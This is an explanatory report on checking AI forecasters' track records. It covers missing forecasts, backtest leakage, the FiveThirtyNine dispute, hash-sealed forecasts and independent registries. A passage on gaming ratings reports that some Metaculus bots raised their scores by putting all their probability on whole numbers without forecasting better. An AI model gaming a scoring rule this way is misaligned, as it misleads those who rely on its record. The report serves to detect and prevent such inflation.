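A complete record also lists the questions that are still open. An outsider can save a copy and check later whether the failed forecasts appear. The resolved, open and canceled forecasts should also add up to the total. If a company has made 600 forecasts and its record lists 240 as resolved, 100 as open and 10 as canceled by the company, then 250 are missing. An outsider can use the deadlines to check whether early resolutions are distorting the results.

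Uneven dates are a weaker sign that forecasts are missing. A record may begin just before a winning streak, have no forecasts from a bad month, or consist largely of forecasts made the day before the outcome. Forecasts can also cluster naturally around elections, so it helps to compare the dates with those of other forecasters who cover the same subjects.

Forecasts can also drop out of the record when a model's name changes. The claim "Version 3 has beaten the market since June" leaves out the results of versions 1 and 2. AI companies have good reasons to replace their models often, but they can keep one record that includes every version and the dates when each was in use. Leaderboards can also drop old versions. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models included only 47.

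Gaps can have innocent explanations, such as clients who paid for confidentiality or questions that proved impossible to settle. The company should be able to show that it decided what to exclude before it knew the outcomes. But if it ran 27 versions privately and never mentioned 26 of them, its public record may show none of these signs. Outsiders could discover the missing forecasts only if someone else had a full list before the outcomes were known, as the FDA did with the drug trials.

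## Forecasts produced after the event

A record that includes every forecast can still be worthless if the forecaster could have known the outcomes. AI forecasters are especially prone to this problem because developers usually test them with backtests. In a backtest, the developer picks a past date, asks the system what will happen next, and tries to keep all later information away from it.

A backtest, which scores a forecaster on questions that have already resolved, is faster than a live test. A live test on questions that resolve within six months takes six months, by which time the developer may have moved on to another model. In a backtest, the same system can answer hundreds of old questions in a day, and the developer can score the answers immediately. People can't take such a test fairly because they already know many of the outcomes, such as who won last year's election. A language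 model, however, learns nothing new after its training ends, so a model trained on text up to October 2023 should in principle be able to make genuine forecasts about November 2023.

Information about the outcome often reaches the model anyway, which is called leakage. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leakage through a model's training data from leakage through the material it reads while forecasting. The choice of questions can also give away answers.

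### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data is supposed to end. Paleka and colleagues point out that this date is meant to warn users about outdated answers and doesn't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. It may apply only to the main stage of training, with later stages adding newer information.

OpenAI gives October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for its model GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When their prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model produced the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting. But if the training data included the meeting, the first answer shows that a developer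 can't find out what a model's training data covers just by asking the model.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know.

Testing a model on events after its release is safer than testing it on events after its training cutoff, because it can't have learned about anything that happened after its release, as long as the developer doesn't update its instructions. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. Using the release date also means that a new model can't be tested on the day it comes out, and that there are few questions to test it on soon afterward.

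### Search results from the future

Most AI forecasters also search the web. In a backtest, the developer limits the search to pages dated before the test date, but those dates are unreliable. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a page from 2022 may have this week's headlines in its sidebar. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January–September 2024 and got a page dated January 14 that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

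Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events, because a search engine's current ranking determines which of them appear. Searching for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 brings up prominent pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with COVID-19. These results would give a strong hint to a system asked to forecast the events of 2020.

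Databases can also leak later information into a backtest. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 could therefore give a forecaster numbers that no investor had at the time.

Some developers filter out pages that mention later events. The filter misses some of these pages, and they can reveal the outcome. It can also make the test too easy by removing pages that originally supported the wrong answer, because live forecasters had to deal with that misleading evidence. An archive of pages saved at the time keeps out later information, but the developer also needs a search method that doesn't rely on later knowledge. Simple keyword matching is one option, but it may find much less useful material.

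### Questions that give away the answer

Suppose someone from 2035 who already knows the answer asks you whether humans will discover alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody could know in 2035 that it was no. Paleka and colleagues use this example to explain how the choice of questions can leak the answer without any information about the event.

A system that detects it is being backtested can infer some answers from the fact that the questions have already resolved. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a developer uses that question in a 2025 backtest because the outcome is already known, the answer has to be no. Likewise, the answer to "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has to be yes if the question appears in a set that had all resolved by January 2024. Early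 resolutions like these also distorted the Metaculus records.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial to answer for the same reason. If a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.18 could answer 10% of its questions perfectly because of this, its score would improve to about 0.16. A developer can prevent this by following Lehmann's rule and counting only questions whose original deadlines have passed.

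Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. The dataset also included altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but weak classifiers, which can only pick up on patterns in the questions, still got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right.

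### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

In 2024 the election forecaster Nate Silver said AI would need 15 or 20 years to become superhuman at forecasting. That September the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, announced that it had already built a superhuman forecaster. It named the bot FiveThirtyNine, after Silver's old website, FiveThirtyEight. The bot used GPT-4o to search for news, list and weigh the arguments on each side, and produce a probability within seconds.

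In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) backtested a bot on 177 Metaculus questions. The bot was 87.7% accurate (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches them is superhuman too. To prevent leakage, they relied on GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and let the bot read only articles published before a certain date.

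Other people began checking these precautions almost immediately. The Center had used the example question of whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, the user habryka described searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with results limited to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 19, 2024.

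After a reply by a user called AdamK, presumably the co-author Adam Khoja, habryka looked at the bot's code again and confirmed that it did check when articles had last been updated, but still doubted that this information was reliable. The writer Gwern Branwen added that if Israel attacked, search engines would rank articles that had predicted the attack higher and articles that had predicted the opposite lower.

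GPT-4o also seemed to have information about events after its cutoff. Halawi, whose forecasting system was an earlier rival, reported that this included Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the House in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) mentions that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

Halawi then ran the Center's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot had a Brier score of 0.195 and the crowd had 0.141. The crowd's lead would be more than three standard errors even if the gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 from question to question, provided the questions were independent. The rerun was informal, and one commenter wanted someone else to check it. It also can't measure how much of the original result came from leakage, because it used different questions.

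FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticized this claim and three others. The company sells AI forecasts and disclosed that if simple bots could be superhuman, "this would obsolete a lot of our work". It pointed out that FiveThirtyNine had beaten the crowd only after the bot's probabilities were rescaled. Rescaling improved the bot's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, while the crowd's forecasts, which were not rescaled, scored 0.0952. FutureSearch also wrongly described how the Center had used the crowd's forecasts, and withdrew the claim when a reader questioned it.

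The bot's final lead was only 0.0018. If it had known the answer to one question on which it would otherwise have said 50%, its average score would have improved by 0.25 ÷ 177 = 0.0014, so two such questions would more than account for the lead. With so few questions, luck could easily account for it too.

The developers replied that they had screened for leaked articles more carefully than the critics assumed. In the announcement, they had already admitted that the bot did poorly on very recent events and that its probabilities were not always consistent. They defended the word "superhuman" there by comparing the bot to image classifiers, which people call superhuman on a standard test even though specially designed images can fool them. The LessWrong version was more cautious and introduced FiveThirtyNine only as "an AI forecasting bot".

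Metaculus invited the Center to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay for the model's use. The professionals beat even a team of the best bots in that quarter's tournament, which makes it unlikely that a simple GPT-4o bot was superhuman. Silver's estimate also looks doubtful, since the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity with superforecasters less than two years later, but the success of later models doesn't validate a flawed test of an earlier one.

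### Measuring the leakage

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, it may have memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared five leading models' scores on older and newer ForecastBench questions, using only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four still did significantly better on the older questions, where their advantage over the crowd was up to 0.061 Brier points larger.

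A model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, and its knowledge gradually goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester can't separate this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions the tester collects. They propose two methods that use other information.

One way to measure leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. Scores should worsen gradually as the model's knowledge gets older, but they will worsen suddenly at the cutoff if the model had memorized earlier outcomes. The size of that sudden change measures the leakage near the cutoff.

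The other method uses a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes, such as an older version with an earlier cutoff. Suppose the model being tested has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.16 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.15 and 0.18 on the same two sets. The older model's score worsens by 0.03, which can't be due to leakage. If the newer model's score would also have worsened by 0.03 without leakage, the other 0.03 of the difference between its scores is due to leakage, and its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.13.

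Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on pairs of models that were alike except for leakage they had planted in one. The methods detected the leakage, gave higher estimates when there was more of it, and found none in the clean models. Among leading commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear case of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models whose before-and-after scores looked suspicious.

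Both methods can give wrong results. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its scores hardly decline, and the newer model's leakage looks larger than it is. The jump method can miss small leaks, especially because news takes time to get into training data.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, its score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. According to Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage improves scores most on events that surprised the crowd and received a lot of coverage. Successes on those events are also the ones a seller would most like to advertise.

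Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure leakage by examining a system's written explanation for each forecast. They split the explanation into claims, find out when each claim first became public, and estimate how much each one affected the forecast. They then calculate what share of the influential reasoning rests on claims made public after the test date. They also built a system that removes those claims and makes a new forecast from the rest.

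The table shows results for three models that used date-limited search on 1,942 questions from before their cutoffs.

| Model | Leaked share of reasoning | After removing late claims | Brier score | After removing late claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

On another 827 questions, which resolved after all three cutoffs, the leaked share was below 1% without search and 16.7–18.5% with search. Nearly all of the leakage with search must have come from the search results, despite the date limit.

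The method can't detect leaked information that a model uses without mentioning it. If a model has memorized an outcome but cites only old evidence, its forecast would appear free of leakage.

Zhang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from removing late claims modest, but the changes of 0.003 to 0.015 are as large as some claimed leads over humans. The system in *AIA Forecaster*, which Stadie helped build, scored 0.108 in its backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of search results. If each forecast drew on 20 results and the leaks were spread at random, 28% of forecasts would have been exposed to at least one leak. Knowing the outcomes of about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the system's whole lead.

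### What a backtest can still support

A backtest can help a developer choose between versions of a system. If two versions use the same model and the same saved pages, they will often benefit about equally from leakage, so the comparison may still be fair. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several systems developed with strict backtests later did well in live contests, though developers who don't use backtests have also stayed competitive.

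The ranking becomes less reliable if one version has more access to leaked information. A newer model's training data may include more of the outcomes, and a better search tool may return more of the wrongly dated pages. In the experiment with Qwen, adding date-limited search improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146 but also raised the leaked share of the reasoning from 5.2% to 13.1%. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best may unintentionally choose the one that relies most on leaked information.

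Backtests can also reveal which subjects a forecaster is weak on. Leakage usually helps a forecaster, so a system that does badly on election questions in a backtest will probably do badly on them live. A good result on elections is less informative because it could come from either skill or leakage.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that any published result would get worse without leakage. But a buyer can't assume a seller's backtest is free of leakage, and checking it would require access to the training data, the search results and the reasons for choosing each question. A narrow lead in a backtest therefore can't establish that a system is better than humans who made their forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

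An outsider can avoid most of this work by checking whether every forecast was published before its outcome was known, which was not the case for FiveThirtyNine's 177 forecasts.

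## Sealed forecasts and independent registries

The simplest way for a forecaster to prove when it made its forecasts is to publish each one immediately, but some forecasters have good reasons not to. A trading company that publishes its odds on an election gives them away to its competitors, and a client who has paid for a forecast may want to keep it private. These forecasters can seal a forecast, which proves its date without revealing its content.

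### How a seal works

In 1610 Galileo wanted credit for a discovery about Saturn that he wasn't ready to announce, so he sent out 37 scrambled letters that he could unscramble later. Johannes Kepler tried to solve the anagram and got a line about two moons of Mars. Galileo's solution was that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. Anagrams make poor seals because they can have more than one solution, so a dishonest sender could choose one after learning the facts.

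Modern seals use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "abc" into 64 characters that begin with ba7816bf. Everyone who enters "abc" gets the same hash, and changing one letter produces a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the sender can't later swap one forecast for another.

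To seal a forecast:

1. The forecaster writes down the question, its resolution rules, the probability and the version of the system.
2. It adds a long random string.
3. It hashes the whole text and publishes the hash somewhere it can't backdate, such as a newspaper or an archive that someone else runs.
4. After the question resolves, it publishes the text and the random string.
5. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the hash from step 3.

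The random string prevents rivals from guessing the sealed forecast. Without it, a rival who knew the standard wording could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. A 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

### Sealing every answer

A forecaster can still cheat by sealing several answers to the same question and opening only the best one, much as the stock swindler does with letters. If it seals both 5% and 95% for each of 100 questions and later opens only the better forecast for each, its record will show a Brier score of 0.0025, and every hash and date will be genuine.

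Outsiders who know there were 200 seals can defeat the trick by giving the unopened ones a bad enough score. If each unopened seal counts as a forecast of 50%, a cheating forecaster still averages 0.126, which looks excellent. If each one counts as completely wrong, with a score of 1, the average is 0.50. That is worse than the 0.45 from opening everything, so the forecaster does better by hiding nothing. In general, the penalty for an unopened seal has to be at least as bad as any score the forecaster might want to hide.

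Sealing many forecasts in a single file also makes cheating harder, because the forecaster has to open all of them or none. If ten yes/no forecasts are sealed separately, a cheat can guarantee a perfect record with 20 seals, one for each possible answer. If all ten are sealed together, the cheat needs 1,024 files to cover every combination of answers. With 300 questions, covering every combination is impossible. The forecaster could still seal 27 different files and open only the most accurate, like a company that tests 27 versions of a model and reports only the best result.

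Counting seals only works if outsiders know about all of them, and a forecaster could have published more seals on another website or under another name. A seal can prove a forecast's date, but proving that the record is complete takes a registry, an independent body that records forecasts before the outcome and publishes all of them with their results.

### The rules of a registry

ForecastBench and Metaculus already work much like registries for AI forecasters. Both choose the questions themselves, so entrants can't pick easy ones. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that updates a bank of questions every night and draws from it at random, taking an equal number from each source. Without that balance, about half the questions would have come from one database of conflicts and protests, which supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 in the original bank. On Metaculus,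 any user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the best ones. This probably produces more interesting questions, but it also gives the moderators more influence over which forecasters do well.

Short deadlines make it harder for people to answer in a bot's place. The institute releases 500 ForecastBench questions at midnight UTC and accepts forecasts until the end of that day, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Metaculus opened its spring 2026 bot questions one at a time, every two hours around the clock, and closed each after 90 minutes. Human help is still possible under both rules. For example, a company with 20 employees could review all 500 ForecastBench questions in a day if each employee took 25.

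A registry also needs a rule for scoring missing forecasts. Under ForecastBench's original rules, a missing forecast on a market question counted as the market price on the due date, which Karger and colleagues acknowledged some people might find "overly-generous". Dominus found 442 entries that did significantly worse than that price, so they would have improved their market scores under this rule by submitting nothing. Dominus reports that by August 2026, missing forecasts counted as 50%, and a system had to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. A well-calibrated forecaster can't expect to gain by skipping questions under the newer rule, because its expected Brier score is never worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast receives.

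Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a skipped question earns 0 points, which is the average score of those who answered it. Skipping therefore helps weak bots and hurts strong ones. The spring winner missed nine questions, on which it would have earned about 170 points at its average of 18.9 per question. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots are not penalized for their worst numeric forecasts.

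Someone has to settle disputes about outcomes. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. They can declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if its wording doesn't fit what happened. Nobody receives a score in either case. Administrators can also correct a resolution later. For its most important questions, Metaculus names a "Resolution Council" in the rules, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

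Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament, or 9%. Annulling questions is fair if the decision doesn't depend on who would benefit, but someone who wanted to improve a forecaster's record could use it to remove misses. A registry can reduce this risk by leaving the decision to people who haven't seen the forecasts. ForecastBench avoids most such decisions by accepting the forecasting sites' resolutions and the databases' latest figures, but it also inherits their mistakes.

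### What a registry publishes

ForecastBench publishes each set of forecasts one day after submission, when most of the questions are still open. Anyone can save a copy and check later that no forecasts are missing. The scoring code is also public, which allowed Dominus, an outsider, to recompute the scores from 423,396 resolved forecasts.

The leaderboard also lists anonymous entries. Companies may be more willing to enter if a bad result won't embarrass them, but an anonymous company can also wait for the results and claim only the good ones. CAGI, a genomics contest, found a reasonable compromise in 2012. Under its *Anonymity Policy*, the organizers named the top predictors and linked all anonymous entries from the same group, so outsiders could see that a method had done well on one challenge and poorly on another.

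Publishing rankings too early can mislead people even if the data are complete. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard for new systems covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April. New systems must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard.

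### Is the system on sale the one in the record?

A seller may advertise one system's record and deliver a different system. Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a season, for instance by switching to a newer model, so one bot's score may combine the results of several systems. Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed throughout the season. Their code and prompts are public, and each is named for the model and search service it uses, as in "metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews".

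Small differences in settings can matter a lot. That bot averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other bots in the spring. A bot with the same model and search service, but set to reason less before answering, averaged 4.6. If a seller says only that its product "runs on GPT-5.1", the buyer can't tell which record applies.

Registries in other fields have stricter rules. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative requires a different name for each new model in its forecasting challenge. FUTURE-TS, a benchmark for predicting data series, has developers report the date they froze the model and the latest date its training data could cover.

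An AI forecasting registry could also require a hash of each system's code, instructions and settings. An auditor could then check whether the product on sale has the same hash. The check wouldn't cover a commercial model that runs on another company's servers, because that company can change the model without telling anyone.

The registry could detect such changes by secretly buying the product and giving it new questions at the same time as the registered version. AI systems often give slightly different answers each time, so the registry would first have to run the registered version repeatedly to measure how much its answers vary. If they typically vary by 2 percentage points and the product's answers differ from them by 10, the buyer is getting a different system.

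Limits on the number of entries also help. A weather contest described in ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* allows each team up to three AI models. With three versions instead of the 27 in the earlier example, the best one's lead over the baseline from luck alone would fall from about 0.011 to about 0.005. Metaculus disqualifies people who enter a competition more than once, but its bot tournaments evidently allow multiple entries, since Preseen had two bots in the spring top five.

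### Three registries compared

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs public predictions about AI, including those of people who never agreed to take part. By mid-August it had logged 12 predictions, settled five, and counted one of those five as a hit. Two AI models check each verdict, which comes with links to archived evidence and a history of changes.

The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so a hit rate of one in five doesn't show how often predictions about AI come true. It also grades some predictions long after their deadlines. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The site added this prediction in June 2026 and graded it as missed, because the number of US radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against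 Hinton's advice, but it doesn't settle whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

The site's simple labels also leave out probabilities. Its one hit was a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Yudkowsky gave this a chance of "at least 16%", while Christiano gave it 8%. A 16% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.71. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but neither had called the event likely.

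| | ForecastBench | Metaculus bot tournaments | AI Forecast Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | A program, at random | Staff and moderators | The site |
| Who settles the outcomes | Forecasting sites and databases | Metaculus administrators | The site, with two AI models as checkers |
| Known funding | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy and sales of forecasting services | Unclear |
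| What it leaves out | Numeric questions (planned for fall 2026) and updated forecasts | Updated forecasts and fixed versions of entrants' bots | Probabilities and less prominent predictions |

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded both of the larger projects, ForecastBench and Metaculus. An earlier version of the ForecastBench paper, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), mentions three years of funding. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus totaling about $11.9 million. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) notes that Metaculus also offers forecasting services to organizations. A buyer who wants two independent registries should know that these two have depended on the same donor, though none of this suggests that their results are biased.

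### What registration changed in other fields

Medicine offers evidence that registration matters. In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers state in advance which outcome will decide whether a treatment works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered, only two (8%) did.

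Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved by then, so new treatments had less to add. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers hadn't had to name the main outcome beforehand, they could have presented some of these trials as successes.

Earthquake scientists went further and gave up control of their forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, asks researchers to hand over their forecasting programs to a testing center, which runs them on a fixed schedule and scores them all against the same official list of earthquakes. The researchers can't quietly adjust a program after a miss, and the center knows which version produced each forecast.

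Even a well-run registry can gather results only as fast as the forecasted events occur. In the California experiment that led to the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, rival groups submitted forecasts for 2006–2010, and only 31 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more struck the test area in that period. AI forecasters can answer far more questions, but they are harder to keep unchanged during a test. A testing center could run a company's code itself, which would at least stop employees from editing the forecasts. But if the code relies on a commercial model, the test can't continue after the provider withdraws that model.

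The CFA Institute, a professional body, publishes the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for investment firms. Firms that claim to follow them must put every fee-paying account they manage at their own discretion into at least one "composite", a group of accounts with a similar strategy. They report the composite's return, so they can include each account without naming the client. Closed accounts stay in the composite's history, and firms can't join simulated results to real ones.

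For confidential forecasts, an AI company could assign each client's question to a group such as "elections" or "interest rates" before making the forecast, then publish the average score of each group. The record would still include forecasts from retired versions, but not backtests. An auditor could check the number of forecasts against the company's invoices and usage logs.

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) have gaps that a version for AI forecasters would need to close. Investment firms choose whether to follow the standards, and outside verification is optional. Firms can also exclude accounts that pay no fees, which gives them some room to test strategies privately and show only the ones that succeed.

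### Rating people who never entered a contest

Most people who make influential predictions never enter a forecasting contest. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "reliability tracking", in which AI would compile track records for these people. The software would collect a person's public statements, sample the dated claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the claims against sources and later events and rate the person separately on each type. A browser tool would show the ratings and warn readers about unreliable sources. Readers could inspect the evidence or change the method.

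Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. For example, checking 1,000 claims using 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $50. That is too much for a reader who only wants to check one article's author, but very little per reader if thousands share the result.

Many public claims are too vague to grade. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings, so a claim with two equally plausible readings, one true and one false, would get half credit. But this could reward vagueness, because a pundit who knew nothing could score 50% by making only such claims. The tool would need to show how vague each person's claims were as well as how often they were right.

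People would also try to game the ratings. They could stick to safe, boring claims or delete old ones that had turned out badly. Forethought proposes tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes them. Registries with precise rules can be gamed too. On questions such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some Metaculus bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making them better forecasters. Human forecasters couldn't easily do the same because they enter such forecasts by hand. Metaculus responded by converting these questions to a format in which the trick doesn't work.

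Choosing which claims to grade can bias a rating, just as choosing which questions to ask can bias a contest. Suppose 120 of a pundit's 200 predictions come true, but only two of the ten most famous do. A site that grades only the famous ones would report 20%. A random sample of 50 would usually give a figure between 48% and 72%, close to the true 60%. Random sampling doesn't settle which sources to trust on controversial subjects. For those, Forethought would let users choose their own sources or mark the claim as disputed.

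Those who gain most from a good rating may also be the most willing to pay the rating service. Even without direct payments, a service may favor the companies it depends on, as critics said of Chatbot Arena's private tests. Those with bad ratings may attack the service, sue it, or set up a friendlier rival. Forethought recommends a fully transparent method that outsiders can audit, partly as a defense against lawsuits. Transparency would expose wrong calculations but might not reveal a gradual shift toward questions that suit a large customer. A registry can guard against this by deciding how it will select questions before it knows who will enter, and by charging every entrant the same fee whatever the result.

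A successful registry could also concentrate trust in a few top-rated forecasters. If everyone copied them, everyone would repeat their mistakes, and agreement among forecasters would stop being evidence, as with the followers Goldman describes. The crowd forecasts used as baselines would become less independent too. Someone could also build up a good record to misuse it later.

Exact ranks encourage this concentration because they make small differences look meaningful. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes a forecaster whose rank ranged from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile, depending on the set of questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, none of the top ten bots was clearly better than the others. A registry could list all ten as tied, show their results by subject, and report how similar their forecasts are. A buyer could then choose two or three good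 forecasters that tend to make different mistakes.

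## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long and unfamiliar ones

A registry can publish results only for questions that have resolved, and most of those had horizons of weeks or months. Decisions about pensions, power stations or nuclear weapons depend on what happens over decades. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-range ones on subjects with plenty of data. Human records have the same gap. Superforecasters earned the title in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

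Skill at short questions may not carry over to long ones, because a habit that helps over a month, such as predicting "no change", can hurt over ten years. If a situation has a 1% chance of changing in any month, a forecast of "no change" will be right 99% of the time over one month, 89% over a year and only 30% over ten years. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, worries that forecasters pick up such habits from short questions without knowing where they came from. Tuning an AI system on questions that resolve within weeks could give it the same habit.

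### Old predictions are hard to grade

Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The available sources had no figures for that exact year.

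Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and there was rarely a baseline to compare them with. They also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the people who ran the best-known exercises never checked the results.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown that experts could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He already had some forecasts that could test this, but the last of the 25-year ones didn't come due until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

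Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The table shows average Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster had an unfair advantage because it used the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

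| Forecaster | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

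The specialists' scores on nuclear weapons were worse over longer periods, but the five-year questions were also easier, because few countries had time to change. Measured against a forecast of "no change", the specialists' skill was zero at 5 years and about 58% at 25. On borders, both groups' skill was about 40% at 5 years and 35% at 25. Raw scores therefore exaggerate how quickly these forecasters lost accuracy.

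Subject expertise helped forecasters on questions about nuclear weapons but not on questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the science of building a bomb is better understood than the causes of secession. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article on the same data, reports that on the 25-year nuclear questions specialists had an AUC of 0.97 and generalists 0.89. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

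These numbers rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. The paper reports that chance would produce the specialists' lead less than one time in a thousand, but that calculation treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and concede that the period was calm. The study shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, but not that a good forecaster can do it on any subject.

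### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to estimate risks to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. Outsiders could try to settle such a dispute by waiting to see which group forecast the short-range questions more accurately.

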